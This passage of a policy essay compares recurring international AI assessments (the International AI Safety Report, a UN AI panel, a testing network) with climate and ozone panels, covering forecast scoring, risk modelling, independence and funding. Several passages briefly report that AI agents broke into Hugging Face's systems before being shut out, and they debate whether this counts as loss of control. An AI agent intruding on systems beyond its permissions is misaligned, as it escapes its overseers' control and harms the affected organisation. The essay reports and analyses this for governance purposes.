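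One of the panel's standing questions is what AI's most pressing dangers are. Because the question stays the same, readers can compare the answers across editions. In 2021 the panel named blind faith in technical solutions, disinformation, discrimination in medicine, and the use of statistics in decisions about justice. The 2026 panel's main conclusions include cybersecurity as a major area of risk, the use of AI in active wars, and the loss of trust in photographs and recordings.

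It is still unclear how much of the difference between editions comes from the new panel. A panel with more security researchers would probably rank cybersecurity higher. The committee could ask a few members of the old panel to answer again, much as testers run an old model on a new benchmark. If the old members also put cybersecurity near the top, the change of panel is probably not the reason.

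Two bodies can also seem to disagree because they answered different questions. AI100's panel concludes that scaling, or using ever more data and compute, is running into constraints on both. Bengio and colleagues write that more compute in initial training continues to improve models. Both can be true, since scaling can still work while becoming too expensive. A standing question such as "How much does a tenfold increase in training compute improve a fixed set of scores?" would show whether the two groups really disagree.

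If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every seven months, it grows about 380-fold in the five years between AI100 reports. Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, quotes the panel as acknowledging that "This report will be out of date by the time you read it". The five-year interval is better suited to questions about public attitudes, institutions or the economy. The panel finds, for example, that AI's impact does not yet show up in macroeconomic data.

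If a panel predicts only "rapid progress", the next panel has little to check. In the Humanistischer Pressedienst interview *„KI ist zu einer prägenden Kraft unserer Welt geworden“*, panel member Iyad Rahwan says the 2021 report was very positive about rapid progress but failed to foresee the "ChatGPT moment". ChatGPT appeared 14 months after that report. Rahwan attributes part of the surprise to the power of scaling, which brought progress without the new conceptual breakthroughs that researchers had thought necessary.

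### Forecasts that someone can score

The second edition of the Safety Report makes two kinds of statement about the future. One is a set of four OECD scenarios for AI progress up to 2030, ranging from stagnation to acceleration. A ministry can use them to check whether its plans would work under very different conditions. But nobody can score them as forecasts, because the OECD gives no probabilities for them and the range is so wide that something close to one of them will almost certainly happen.

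The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies predictions, helped with the edition's capability forecasts. It also runs a panel in which the same experts answer questions about AI every month. The organizers of such a panel write questions with a deadline and a clear test of the outcome. Members give probabilities and reasons, and the organizers score the answers once the outcome is known.

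If 40 of 100 members leave between rounds, the organizers should compare the answers of the 60 who took part both times. A question with a fixed deadline also changes between rounds, because less time remains. Suppose experts see a 20% chance of some event within five years, spread evenly over time. If a year passes without the event, the same view implies only about a 16% chance over the remaining four years, so an expert who still answers 20% has become more worried.

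The usual way of scoring probabilities is the Brier score:

Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Here is an invented forecaster with three questions:

| Question | Probability | Outcome | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will a model pass a given test by June? | 90% | Yes (1) | 0.01 |
| Will a company release a certain model by June? | 60% | Yes (1) | 0.16 |
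| Will a certain law take effect by June? | 20% | No (0) | 0.04 |

The Brier score, where lower is better, is (0.01 + 0.16 + 0.04) ÷ 3 = 0.07. Someone who answers 50% every time gets 0.25. Exaggerating confidence worsens the expected score. A forecaster who believes an event has a 70% chance can expect 0.21 by saying 70%, but 0.30 by saying 100%.

Forecasts about AI have sometimes scored badly. In a 2022 tournament, the institute asked whether AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters, who have excellent prediction records, gave this a 2.3% chance on average, and experts gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached that level in July 2025, so the average forecasts get Brier scores of 0.95 and 0.84, where 1 is the worst possible.

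Benjamin Todd found other misses when he scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd had expected faster progress than most, but he predicted a top score of 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026, and models had reached 94% by September.

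Todd's results are good evidence that forecasters were too cautious about this period, but weaker evidence about who will be right next time. When models improve faster than expected, forecasts for mathematics, coding and company revenue tend to be wrong together, so 50 missed forecasts may amount to only a few independent mistakes.

Scoring is also of little use for judging forecasts of rare catastrophes. If one expert gives an event a 1% chance, another gives it 0.1%, and it does not happen, their Brier scores differ by only about 0.0001, even though their estimates differ tenfold.

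Teams that make predictions should not be the only ones grading them. The investor Nathan Benaich publishes predictions in an annual report on AI and grades them the next year. His announcement of the latest edition, *The State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026), lists successful predictions, such as an open model overtaking OpenAI's o1. Publishing and grading predictions is good practice, but readers need the full list, including the misses, and preferably an outside grader.

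Assessment teams could score their ordinary findings as well. Suppose a team defines "likely" as at least 66% and uses it for 30 predictions. If 12 come true, the team was overconfident. If 29 do, it could have used a stronger word for many of them.

### What a risk model adds

A forecast often gives only an overall probability, but a quantitative risk model estimates each step towards a harm separately, so someone comparing editions can see which step changed. For example, an estimate might rise from 20 break-ins a year to 45 because attempts went from 1,000 to 1,500 and the success rate from 2% to 3%. If the number of attempts comes from records and the success rate from expert opinion, half of the change, in proportional terms, depends on opinion.

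Drawing partly on a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson and colleagues examine two approaches. One follows selected scenarios from hazard to harm and estimates how likely and severe each one is. The other uses a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability of each event depends on the events that lead to it. Such a network can account for the fact that an attacker who gets past the first defence is probably skilled, and so more likely to get past the next.

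A Bayesian network also has a fixed rule for using new evidence. Suppose experts think there is a 10% chance that a model can give real help with a certain attack. It then passes a test that 80% of helpful models and 20% of unhelpful ones would pass. The new probability is:

(0.1 × 0.8) ÷ (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.31, or 31%

A later team can check the rise from 10% to 31% line by line and replace the 20% if the test proves easier than people thought.

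The input estimates are the weak point. Jackson and colleagues report that well-calibrated estimates are difficult to get from experts, and a large network needs many of these. Errors also multiply through a chain. With five steps, if each estimate could be off by a factor of three in either direction, the result could be off by a factor of about 12 if the errors are independent (3^√5) and 243 if they are all in the same direction (3⁵). Experts who share a wrong belief about AI will tend to err in the same direction.

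Jackson and colleagues describe one framework whose lead developer co-authored their paper. It gives bands of risk instead of precise figures and requires assessors to record their assumptions and uncertainty. Bands avoid false precision when the inputs are this rough, but they can hide or exaggerate change. A risk could triple and stay within one band, or cross into the next after a very small revision.

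It is also unclear who should build and check the models, how many kinds of harm they should cover, and how to validate them when the final event has never occurred. The EU's Code of Practice calls for companies to do "state of the art" risk modelling, but Jackson and colleagues find no consensus on what that is. A single number for all AI risk would be very hard to defend, so assessment teams should probably start with one or two well-studied harms, such as cyberattacks, and publish the inputs to their models.

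### Too cautious or too alarming

Some critics think consensus reports understate risk because the wording everyone can accept is often the mildest. The historian Naomi Oreskes and her colleagues call this tendency in climate science "erring on the side of least drama." The climate panel's 2007 range for sea-level rise left out future rapid changes in ice-sheet flow because the authors could not estimate them well. The projections in the panel's next report were higher.

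The record on AI capabilities shows the same pattern. The AI100 panel of 2021 did not foresee ChatGPT, and most of the forecasters Todd scored expected too little progress. The Safety Report's statement that current systems cannot pose loss-of-control risks is harder to judge. Five months later, agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as a situation with no clear path to regaining it, and Hugging Face shut the agents out, so the statement was still correct by the report's definition. However, a reader in February would hardly have expected such a break-in by July.

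Other critics think these reports are alarmist. A consensus process can let through an alarming mistake, as it did when the climate panel's 2007 assessment falsely stated that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. That error helped bring about the outside review of 2010.

The choice of subject can make AI look more dangerous too. The Safety Report concentrates on emerging risks and mentions benefits briefly, so someone who reads nothing else may get a gloomy picture even if every sentence is correct. Similarly, a company's inability to rule out a danger involving biological weapons appears among the year's key developments, where a hurried reader could mistake it for evidence that the danger exists.

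The sentence about employment is hardly alarmist, and the range of views among the contributors also makes a simple charge of alarmism less plausible. The second edition's senior advisers include Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who have warned that AI could end human civilization. They also include the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expects modest economic effects over the next decade, and Arvind Narayanan. Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, a member of the writing group, argue that AI is a "normal technology" whose effects will take decades to spread.

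There is a stronger case that experts have understated AI's progress than that they have exaggerated it. But people can underestimate what a model will be able to do and still overestimate how many criminals will use it, how well their attacks will work or how many jobs will disappear. Very few predictions about harm are specific enough to be scored, so there is little evidence on whether experts have understated or exaggerated it.

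### A minimum set of fixed features

Assessment teams could make editions much easier to compare with four fixed features:

- **Standing questions.** Perhaps 10 to 20 questions keep the same wording and definitions. Other chapters can change freely.
- **Graded certainty.** Each answer has a confidence level, and a probability range where the evidence supports one. The range appears next to the word every time.
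- **A change log.** For each answer, the team records whether the evidence, the method, the scope or only the wording changed.
- **Scored predictions.** Each edition contains some predictions with a probability, a deadline and a named source for the outcome. An outsider scores them in a later edition.

Here is an invented entry for a single question:

| | 2027 edition | 2028 edition |
|---|---|---|
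| Question | How long a software task can AI agents complete 80% of the time? | The same |
| Answer | 10 hours | 30 hours |
| Certainty | Medium confidence: two test series that roughly agree | Low confidence: one series with few tasks over 20 hours |
| Change log | New question | New models and new tasks; the 2027 figure on the new tasks is 8 hours |
| Prediction | 70% chance that the next answer exceeds 20 hours | It did; Brier score 0.09 |

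Readers can use the change log to compare the later figure of 30 hours with the recalculated eight hours instead of the original 10. The later figure is higher, but the certainty row shows that it deserves less trust.

These features make reports somewhat less flexible. A standing question can become irrelevant, in which case the team can answer it one last time alongside its replacement and then retire it. A team may also be tempted to predict only what it is already sure of, so someone outside the team can choose which events to predict. If there is money for only one of the four features, the change log is probably the best choice, because the writers already know why they changed a sentence and readers have no other way to find out.

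## The bodies that now repeat AI assessments

A change log is useful only if an assessment has another edition. The Safety Report and the UN Panel's reports are the two international assessments now published repeatedly, and the Network's members produce some of the measurements they use.

| | Safety Report | UN Panel | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founding act | Mandate from the governments at the Bletchley summit, November 2023 | General Assembly resolution 79/325, August 2025 | Joint mission statement, November 2024 |
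| Mandate | Review the evidence without recommending policies | Report every year without prescribing policies | Develop common ways of testing advanced AI |
| Scope | Emerging risks of general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI | Measurement and evaluation of advanced AI |
| Who picks the experts | The UK chose the chair; governments and international organisations nominate advisers | The General Assembly appoints them from the Secretary-General's list | Member institutes use their own staff |
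| Who approves the text | The chair and the writers | The Panel's members | The member institutes |
| Rhythm | Two editions a year apart, with two short updates between them | Annual reports, with briefs in between | No fixed schedule |
| Funding | UK government support, no total given | No donors or budget named | No common budget stated |
| Secretariat | UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and Mila, a research institute in Montreal | UN digital technology office, with staff from other UN agencies | The UK has coordinated since December 2025 |
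| End date | None stated; third edition apparently not announced | None for the Panel; members' terms end in February 2029 | None stated |

### The Safety Report

After the Bletchley summit, the UK government commissioned Bengio to chair the report. His team published an interim version in May 2024, the first edition in January 2025, short updates in October and November 2025, and the second edition in February 2026.

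Governments can comment on the *International AI Safety Report* but cannot veto anything in it. For the second edition, 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated one adviser, according to the abstract by Bengio and colleagues. The advisers gave only technical feedback, and the chair has ultimate responsibility for the text. If an adviser's disagreement persists, the procedures published by the UK government allow the report to note the dissenting view.

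The United States is missing from the list of 29. It had put forward an expert for the first edition, according to the UK government's *First International AI Safety Report to inform discussions at AI Action Summit*. Bengio has said that the US government commented on drafts of the second edition but declined to back the final version. This probably changed the content very little, since researchers from American universities wrote parts of the report and the big American AI companies still reviewed it. The loss is political, because ministers elsewhere can no longer tell their American counterparts that the US government supported the findings.

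The report depends heavily on the United Kingdom. Nine of the 14 people in the secretariat work for AISI, and the other five work for Mila, which Bengio founded. AISI also publishes its own test results, so its staff help run an assessment that may have to judge their colleagues' work. The writers have full discretion over the content, which offers some protection against this conflict. The British Crown owns the copyright, but the licence lets anyone reuse the text. If the UK withdrew, another host could legally build on the existing editions, though it would have to find its own staff and money.

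Bengio and colleagues give two reasons for limiting the second edition to emerging risks. The evidence on these risks is especially uncertain, so careful analysis is more valuable there, and the UN Panel could cover the broader concerns. This division of labour makes sense, but it was risky at the time, because the Safety Report left privacy, bias and environmental effects to a panel whose members began their terms nine days after the second edition came out. The second edition did keep chapters on jobs and human autonomy, which the UN Panel also covers.

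As of early December 2026, no one appears to have publicly announced a third edition, or a host or budget for one. Work may be under way without an announcement. Planning for the second edition began in February 2025, a year before publication. If planning for a third began today and took as long, the report would appear in December 2027, 22 months after the second.

### The UN Panel and the vote of February 2026

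The UN General Assembly adopted the UN Panel's founding resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), without a vote. The United States could have requested one. It requested a vote the same day on a resolution about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states, and cast the only vote against it, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

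The United States requested a recorded vote when the General Assembly appointed the Panel's 40 members in February 2026. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* records 117 votes in favour, two against (the United States and Paraguay) and two abstentions (Tunisia and Ukraine). The remaining 72 of the 193 member states did not vote. The Inquirer reports that America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China.

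The US representative objected to the Panel "as currently constituted" and called it a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". In her view, the UN should focus on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and should not try to regulate or stifle technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. This is a weak objection to the Panel itself, which cannot set or enforce rules. It is a stronger objection to what could follow, since governments could cite the Panel's findings when they negotiate binding rules. But the United States could refuse to join any resulting treaty.

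Ukraine supported the Panel but had "serious reservations" about the expert whom Russia had nominated. Ukraine's representative said this person helped manage a leading state-owned bank and so might have a conflict of interest. The Assembly voted on the list as a whole, so Ukraine could not vote against one name without voting against the other 39.

The list came from an open call that ran for about five weeks in the autumn of 2025. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, according to the UN Panel's *FAQ*. The Secretary-General chose 40 based on expertise, discipline, region and gender, and also considered nominations from governments. The list has 19 women and 21 men, with no more than two people of any nationality.

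### What the UN Panel has published

At its first meeting, on 3 March 2026, the Panel elected Bengio and the Philippine journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs. It met in person in Madrid in April and released its preliminary report on 1 July, less than four months after the first meeting. The Safety Report's team took a year to produce its second edition. The Panel's short schedule probably explains why it called the report preliminary. It has announced its first comprehensive report for 2027.

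All 40 members' terms end on 11 February 2029. If the annual report continues to come out in the spring or summer, the current members can finish the 2027 and 2028 reports but not the 2029 report. An entirely new group could then have to take over the series without anyone who remembers why a finding changed.

Military uses are outside the Panel's mandate. This exclusion is clear for a drone's targeting system but much less clear for a general-purpose model, which can write malicious software for both a criminal gang and an army. The Panel can assess the gang's use but not the army's, so a government that reads only the Panel's reports will see only part of the danger from such a model.

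Between annual reports, the UN Panel can publish thematic briefs on subjects it chooses. It has issued at least two since July. The September brief on the Hugging Face attack came out two months after OpenAI identified the agents as its own, so governments did not have to wait for the next annual report. The Panel released it as an advance unedited version for the week world leaders gathered in New York. The brief distinguishes what the attack showed from what more capable agents might do later. It neither predicts a severe loss of control nor treats the uncertainty as a sign that AI systems will remain controllable. The Panel also suggests that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security, because a failure at one company could spread across borders.

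The November brief covers what countries need to benefit from AI. UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, a summary from a UN staff network on innovation, reports that the brief finds documented benefits from AI applications built for specific tasks in health and farming. The brief also gives examples of how countries build their own capacity, such as national training programmes, shared computing, and locally developed language resources. China had urged the Panel in February to make capacity-building a core issue, and other developing countries had made similar requests. The members may have chosen the subject in response to those requests, or simply because they thought it important. CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* reports that the founding resolution also lets the co-chairs discuss the Panel's work with the General Assembly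 up to twice a year and hear governments' views.

### How independent the UN Panel is

In a June 2026 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, Oweke compared the UN Panel with the UN's climate panel and its biodiversity equivalent, IPBES. In those two bodies, governments help choose the questions, review drafts and approve the summaries, while experts remain responsible for judging the evidence. The climate panel takes six to seven years per cycle of reports, and IPBES takes three.

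The UN Panel works faster and gives governments less influence, though negotiators disagreed about how much they should have. The bloc of developing countries, which Oweke represented in AI negotiations, wanted governments to be able to give the Panel administrative guidance and have more say in nominations. Richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. They mostly got their way, because the resolution lets governments express their views but gives them no right to approve the reports.

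A government that dislikes a finding of the UN Panel can say it never agreed to it, which is harder to do with a climate summary it has approved. But the lack of government approval also means that no government can delete a finding. This is probably a good tradeoff for a subject that changes within months, since line-by-line approval by 193 states could easily take longer than the findings stay current.

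Protecting the Panel from technology companies had much wider support in the negotiations. Even so, four of the 40 members have their main job at big American technology firms, and Oweke doubts that the Panel can shield itself from these firms' influence. The Panel is more confident, saying that members serve in a personal capacity and must disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that could create a conflict.

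When a member discloses an interest, colleagues learn about it, but the member still has it. Four people cannot outvote 36, but they could have more influence on a particular passage. Suppose six members draft the findings on how well companies' safeguards work, and three of them work for companies that sell AI models. The other 34 members may not know the subject well enough to notice what the draft leaves out. Excluding company staff altogether would also have a drawback, because outsiders know least about the strongest models.

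Much therefore depends on the Panel's procedures, and Oweke points out that the resolution does not explain how to set them. At the climate panel and IPBES, a meeting of all member states decides the rules for conflicts of interest, drafting and decisions. At the UN Panel, the co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs must both write and apply the rules. During the February vote, the UK asked the Panel's members to agree how they would write reports, use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish what they agreed. The answer on scientific integrity in the UN Panel's *FAQ* covers only disclosure and members serving in a personal capacity, not how the Panel settles disputes between members.

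Oweke reports that governments wanted the UN staff in the Panel's secretariat to help only with administration and logistics, and did not want the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies to do this work alone. UN agencies compete for mandates and shrinking donor funds, which gives them a reason to promote their own role in AI. The Office still coordinates the secretariat, with staff from the telecommunications agency ITU and from UNESCO. According to the Panel, the secretariat also gives "other substantive support" when members ask for it.

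This role is wider than the one Oweke describes. If a member asks the staff for a summary of research on AI in schools, for example, the staff decide which studies the member sees first. The Panel stresses that the secretariat does not direct its scientific work and that its findings need no UN approval, but the staff still influence what the experts read. Formally, the Panel is better protected from governments than from its members' employers or its own secretariat.

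The Panel's *FAQ* lists no donors or budget, so outsiders cannot tell from it whether a few governments or companies cover most of the costs.

### The Network drops "safety"

Institutes and government offices from ten members launched the Network in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. The members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. In the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission Statement* (2024), they set themselves four priorities:

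- **Research** on the risks and capabilities of advanced AI
- **Testing**, including joint exercises and common best practices
- **Guidance**, such as shared approaches to interpreting test results
- **Inclusion** of countries in all regions and at all levels of development

The statement sets no budget, secretariat or end date. Many of its promises apply only "as appropriate", so a member can share nothing without breaking them.

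At a meeting in San Diego in early December 2025, the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK became its coordinator. It still had its ten original members, despite its aim of involving every region. None is in Latin America, and Kenya is the only one in Africa.

The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the change as a way for the science of measurement to keep pace with AI. Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, said the Network's mission was to make trust "the foundation of progress". Adam Beaumont, then AISI's interim director, argued that testing has to be global because companies develop and deploy AI globally. There was also a practical reason for a new name, since the UK had already replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its own institute's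 name and the US institute had become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

The members may have changed their priorities along with the name. The 2024 founding statement was largely about understanding risks and reducing harm. The 2025 announcement instead connects testing with public trust, AI adoption, new jobs and business opportunities. It never mentions risk, and the word "safety" appears only in the old name. Lawfare describes a similar shift in the G7's statements on AI, from safety concerns towards prosperity.

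The name alone is weak evidence, however, because a test of whether an agent helps with fraud is safety work whatever its sponsors call it. A neutral name may also make it easier for the US government to stay, given its hostility to the UN Panel. If so, giving up a word in the name helped the members keep a country whose companies build many of the strongest models.

The Network's publications are better evidence. Its July 2026 guide omits how to interpret test results, although the founding statement had listed interpretation as an example of the guidance the Network would give. Governments need this part most, because a minister who learns that a model solved 60% of a set of hacking puzzles still doesn't know whether that is dangerous. One guide does not prove that the members have abandoned the question, but if later guides also omit it, critics of the new name will have a much stronger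 case.

### How the three depend on each other

A test result can pass through all three bodies. An institute in the Network might find that a new model can complete a certain kind of cyberattack. The Safety Report weighs this result against other studies, and the UN Panel may then cite the Safety Report when it briefs governments. If the institute's test was faulty, the same mistake could appear in three documents, and a minister might take them for three confirmations. Assessment teams can reduce this danger by citing the original test each time, so readers can see there was only one test.

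The assessments can help the Network in return. The Safety Report's list of gaps in the evidence would be a good guide to what the institutes could measure next, though they are not obliged to use it.

AISI has a role in both the Network and the Safety Report, so a change in UK government policy could disrupt two of the three bodies at once. The UN Panel is less exposed to any one government's decisions.

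Bengio helps lead both the Safety Report and the UN Panel, but he has much less power in the UN Panel. He is ultimately responsible for the Safety Report's text, while he co-chairs the UN Panel with Ressa and works with 38 other members. He also helps lead LawZero, a nonprofit he founded to develop safer AI. His roles in both assessments make it easier to avoid duplicated work, but one person's view of which risks matter can shape both reports. If Bengio stepped down, both would need a new leader.

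Despite his two roles, the Safety Report and the UN Panel define loss of control differently. The Hugging Face attack was not a loss of control by the Safety Report's definition, which requires that people have no clear path to regaining it. But the UN Panel's September brief applies the term whenever humans "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" an autonomous AI system, and the attack arguably fits that for as long as it lasted. A minister who reads both could conclude that loss of control went from impossible in February to real in September, though part of the difference comes from the definitions.

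Both assessments cover AI capabilities, cyberattacks, jobs and human autonomy. On other topics, each relies on the other continuing. Without a third Safety Report, the UN Panel will have to cover the most advanced systems in much more depth, along with schools, farming, culture and the rest of its mandate. If the UN Panel stops, neither will cover privacy, bias and environmental effects unless the Safety Report takes up those topics again.

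None of the three bodies has the full support of both the United States and China, the two governments that matter most for advanced AI. The United States belongs to the Network, but it voted against appointing the UN Panel's members and did not back the second Safety Report. China nominated an adviser to the Safety Report and voted for the UN Panel's members, but it does not belong to the Network. American and Chinese researchers serve on the UN Panel as individuals, but their governments' testing institutes do not work together in the Network. Having both countries check a result would therefore require some other arrangement.

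## Mandates, money and staff that keep an assessment going

The AI bodies are too new to show what makes an assessment last, but environmental bodies have repeated theirs since the late 1980s. The UN's climate panel has completed six editions. IPBES, its counterpart for biodiversity, took much of its structure from the climate panel. Three expert panels report to the governments that joined the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phases out ozone-depleting chemicals. By contrast, the Millennium Ecosystem Assessment, a worldwide study of the state of nature by about 1,360 experts, stopped after one edition.

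| | Start | What requires the next report | Main reports | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate panel | 1988 | A new decision by its 195 member governments | 1990, 1995, 2001, 2007, 2014, 2023 | About $9 million a year |
| IPBES | 2012 | A work programme that member governments adopt | Global assessment in 2019, second due in 2028 | $43.5 million planned for 2014–2018 |
| Ozone panels | 1989 | The treaty | Every two to four years since 1989 | Roughly $5 million a year for the treaty's whole secretariat and meetings |
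| Millennium Ecosystem Assessment | 2001 | Nothing | 2005 | About $24 million in total |

Their histories suggest that seven things help keep an assessment going: a mandate that renews automatically, a user who needs the next edition, money from several sources, permanent staff, staggered terms of office, an archive, and protection from people who dislike the findings.

### A duty to report, and someone who needs the report

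The ozone panels have the strongest mandate of the four because a treaty requires each new edition, so nobody has to argue for it. Article 6 of the Montreal Protocol obliges governments to review the treaty's limits at least every four years, using the latest scientific, technical and economic evidence, and to convene expert panels at least a year beforehand.

Governments also need these reports because they can use them to tighten the limits on chemicals already in the treaty without ratifying a new agreement. The 1987 text only required countries to halve their use of the main CFCs, gases then common in fridges and spray cans. In 1990, a year after the first panel reports, governments agreed that rich countries would phase out these gases by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date to 1996. Developing countries also want the reports because the technology panel estimates how much money they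 need to switch to other chemicals. Governments use the estimate when they refill the treaty's fund, for example with $965 million for 2024–2026.

The drawbacks are a slow routine and a narrow subject. Four years is a reasonable interval for chemicals that stay in the air for decades. But if the length of tasks that AI agents can complete doubles every four months, it grows about 4,000-fold between two such reports. The panels also know exactly which chemicals they have to cover, whereas AI has no comparably clear scope. Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025), in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, attribute part of the treaty's success to its clear scope.

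A legal duty to produce a report can still fail if the government responsible does not want the report. A US law of 1990 requires a national climate assessment at least every four years. The first came out in 2000, and the second came out in 2009 after environmental groups sued and won. In April 2025 the government dismissed the several hundred authors working on the sixth assessment. The law gave the environmental groups grounds to sue, but countries could hardly sue one another over a late AI report.

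The climate panel has no end date, but its members must agree by consensus on a timetable for each set of reports. Going by the dates in the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *64th Session of the IPCC (IPCC-64)* (2026), the gap between editions has grown from five years to nine. The next edition has an obvious use in the global stocktake, a review of the world's progress under the Paris climate agreement that should conclude in 2028. Many rich countries, small island states and the poorest countries want all three main reports by then. Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya are among those resisting that deadline (Basu, 2026, *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues*). They argue that authors, reviewers and governments need more time. Members had failed to agree on the timetable six times in nearly three years when they put off the decision again in December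 2026, until a meeting in Singapore in March.

*Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) lists the four timetables under discussion. The slowest would finish in July 2029, too late for the stocktake. The fastest would deliver the reports in May, July and September 2028, so only the first would be out before the stocktake's technical phase ends in June. But the panel chose the authors only in August 2025, so the fastest timetable would give them less than three years to write the first report. Having a user with a fixed date keeps a report relevant, but it also gives any government that wants a weaker review a reason to delay the report.

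No decision at the UN's meeting on AI governance depends on the UN Panel's annual report, and delegates could meet without one. Governments could strengthen the link by copying the ozone treaty, for example by agreeing to refill a shared fund for AI testing only after the Panel has estimated what poorer countries need.

### Money that does not depend on one government

The United States used to be one of the climate panel's largest funders. In 2024 it gave nearly $1.45 million, more than a quarter of a $5.3 million budget, according to Earth.Org's *What Is the IPCC*. In January 2026 President Trump ordered US agencies to stop taking part in and funding 66 international organisations, as the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026) announced. These included the climate panel and IPBES, according to IISD's *US Withdraws from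 65 International Organizations*.

The climate panel already had a deficit. In 2025 it received 3.8 million Swiss francs and spent 6.9 million, which left 14.7 million in reserve. In March 2026 the secretariat of the IPCC (2026) calculated what would happen under three spending plans. If contributions stayed at the 2025 level, the panel would have this much left, in millions of Swiss francs:

| End of year | Spending as planned | Significant cuts | Severe cuts |
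|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 9.7 | 10.1 | 10.2 |
| 2027 | 3.7 | 6.8 | 10.9 |
| 2028 | −0.1 | 4.9 | 11.7 |
| 2029 | −3.0 | 3.7 | 12.5 |

Each balance is the previous one plus 3.8 million in contributions, minus the year's spending. For 2027 in the first column, that is 9.7 + 3.8 − 9.8 = 3.7. The secretariat wants to keep five million in reserve for an orderly closure in case the panel has to close. Without cuts, the balance would fall below that reserve in 2027, and the panel would run out of money by the end of 2028.

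In theory, the panel could solve the problem with severe cuts, by holding all meetings online and no longer translating or printing its reports. But online meetings exclude some of the governments whose support makes the reports worth having. More than 30 African countries had warned of unreliable electricity and internet connections before the panel's online meeting in December 2026, and fewer than 10 managed to take part, a negotiator from Chad said in Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026).

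That meeting took place because of a different weakness, the lack of an agreed budget for 2027. The panel had money, but the secretariat may not spend it without a budget. After the March meeting the chair, Jim Skea, felt no "existential angst" about funding, according to Inside Climate News' *Global Climate Panel Faces Strife, Potential Funding Crunch*. By December he was calling the situation "existential". Some governments had objected to budget proposals that seemed to favour a particular timetable, so a dispute about dates nearly halted the panel's other work. On 4 December members agreed on a partial budget for 2027. Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reports that Robert Vautard, one of the panel's co-chairs, called the press release about it "misleading" because work would continue only "under very difficult conditions".

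An AI body could avoid a funding gap with a rule that the old budget continues until members agree on a new one. Governments would lose some control, because none could threaten to block the budget to get its way on another issue. That seems acceptable if it keeps the report on time, since a late report would be out of date within months.

Several funders are safer than one, but dealing with them takes staff time, and each may want a say in which topics are assessed. The money they promise may also arrive late. By mid-2026 the climate panel had received only 19% of that year's approved budget, according to the Pacific news service PINA. IPBES ran short of money in 2017 and postponed two planned assessments. One of them, on invasive species, came out in 2023.

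The Millennium Ecosystem Assessment also had several funders, including the World Bank, the Global Environment Facility and private foundations, but they had all paid for only one project. No group of governments had committed to a second, and the team dispersed once the reports were out. Governments then spent years negotiating a permanent successor, IPBES, whose first global assessment appeared in 2019, 14 years after the Millennium Assessment.

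### Staff, terms of office and archives

Volunteers write the climate panel's reports, but the panel has a permanent secretariat in Geneva. The World Meteorological Organization hosts the secretariat and charges 300,000 francs a year for administrative support. Permanent staff know which experts delivered their chapters last time and why the rules exist. They also cost money when no report is due, and they have an interest in keeping the body going even if it is no longer needed.

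The staff who support the three working groups are more exposed to funding cuts, because the countries of the groups' co-chairs usually pay for them. In February 2025 the US space agency NASA ended the contract for the team supporting the group on cutting emissions. The other two groups kept their teams, which other countries paid for. If the UK stopped supporting the Safety Report, the report would lose most of its staff at once.

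Terms of office can favour continuity or fresh judgement. The climate panel elects its leaders, called the bureau, for a whole cycle. The present bureau took office in July 2023 and is responsible for the reports from outline to publication, but all its members could leave together afterwards. The ozone treaty's technology panel staggers terms of up to four years, so its membership changes gradually.

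The terms of the UN Panel's 40 members now all end together. The General Assembly could stagger them by appointing a third of the next group for one year, a third for two years and a third for three, and giving everyone after them three years. Then 13 or 14 members would change each year, and at least 26 who had worked on the previous report would remain. The drawback is that the Assembly would have to appoint members every year, and each round could bring another contested vote.

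An archive lets a new team check what the old one did, but it is easy to cut because the loss goes unnoticed until someone needs an old file. The climate panel keeps the data behind its reports in a Data Distribution Centre, which has relied on in-kind contributions from Germany, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States, according to a budget document (IPCC, 2025). The panel had also made exceptional payments to the centre from its own funds. All three spending plans of March 2026 end those payments, even the plan without other big cuts.

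An AI archive should have copies in at least two countries, with a closed section for hazardous tests. When the US government website that held the national climate assessments went offline in the summer of 2025, readers could still find copies in another federal agency's library, but only because somebody had put them there. The archive would also need staff who keep its contents usable. Jackson and colleagues argue that risk models likewise need institutions that can maintain and update them. Authors would lose some freedom, because having to file their reasons would stop them from quietly changing their methods.

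### Protection from people who dislike the findings

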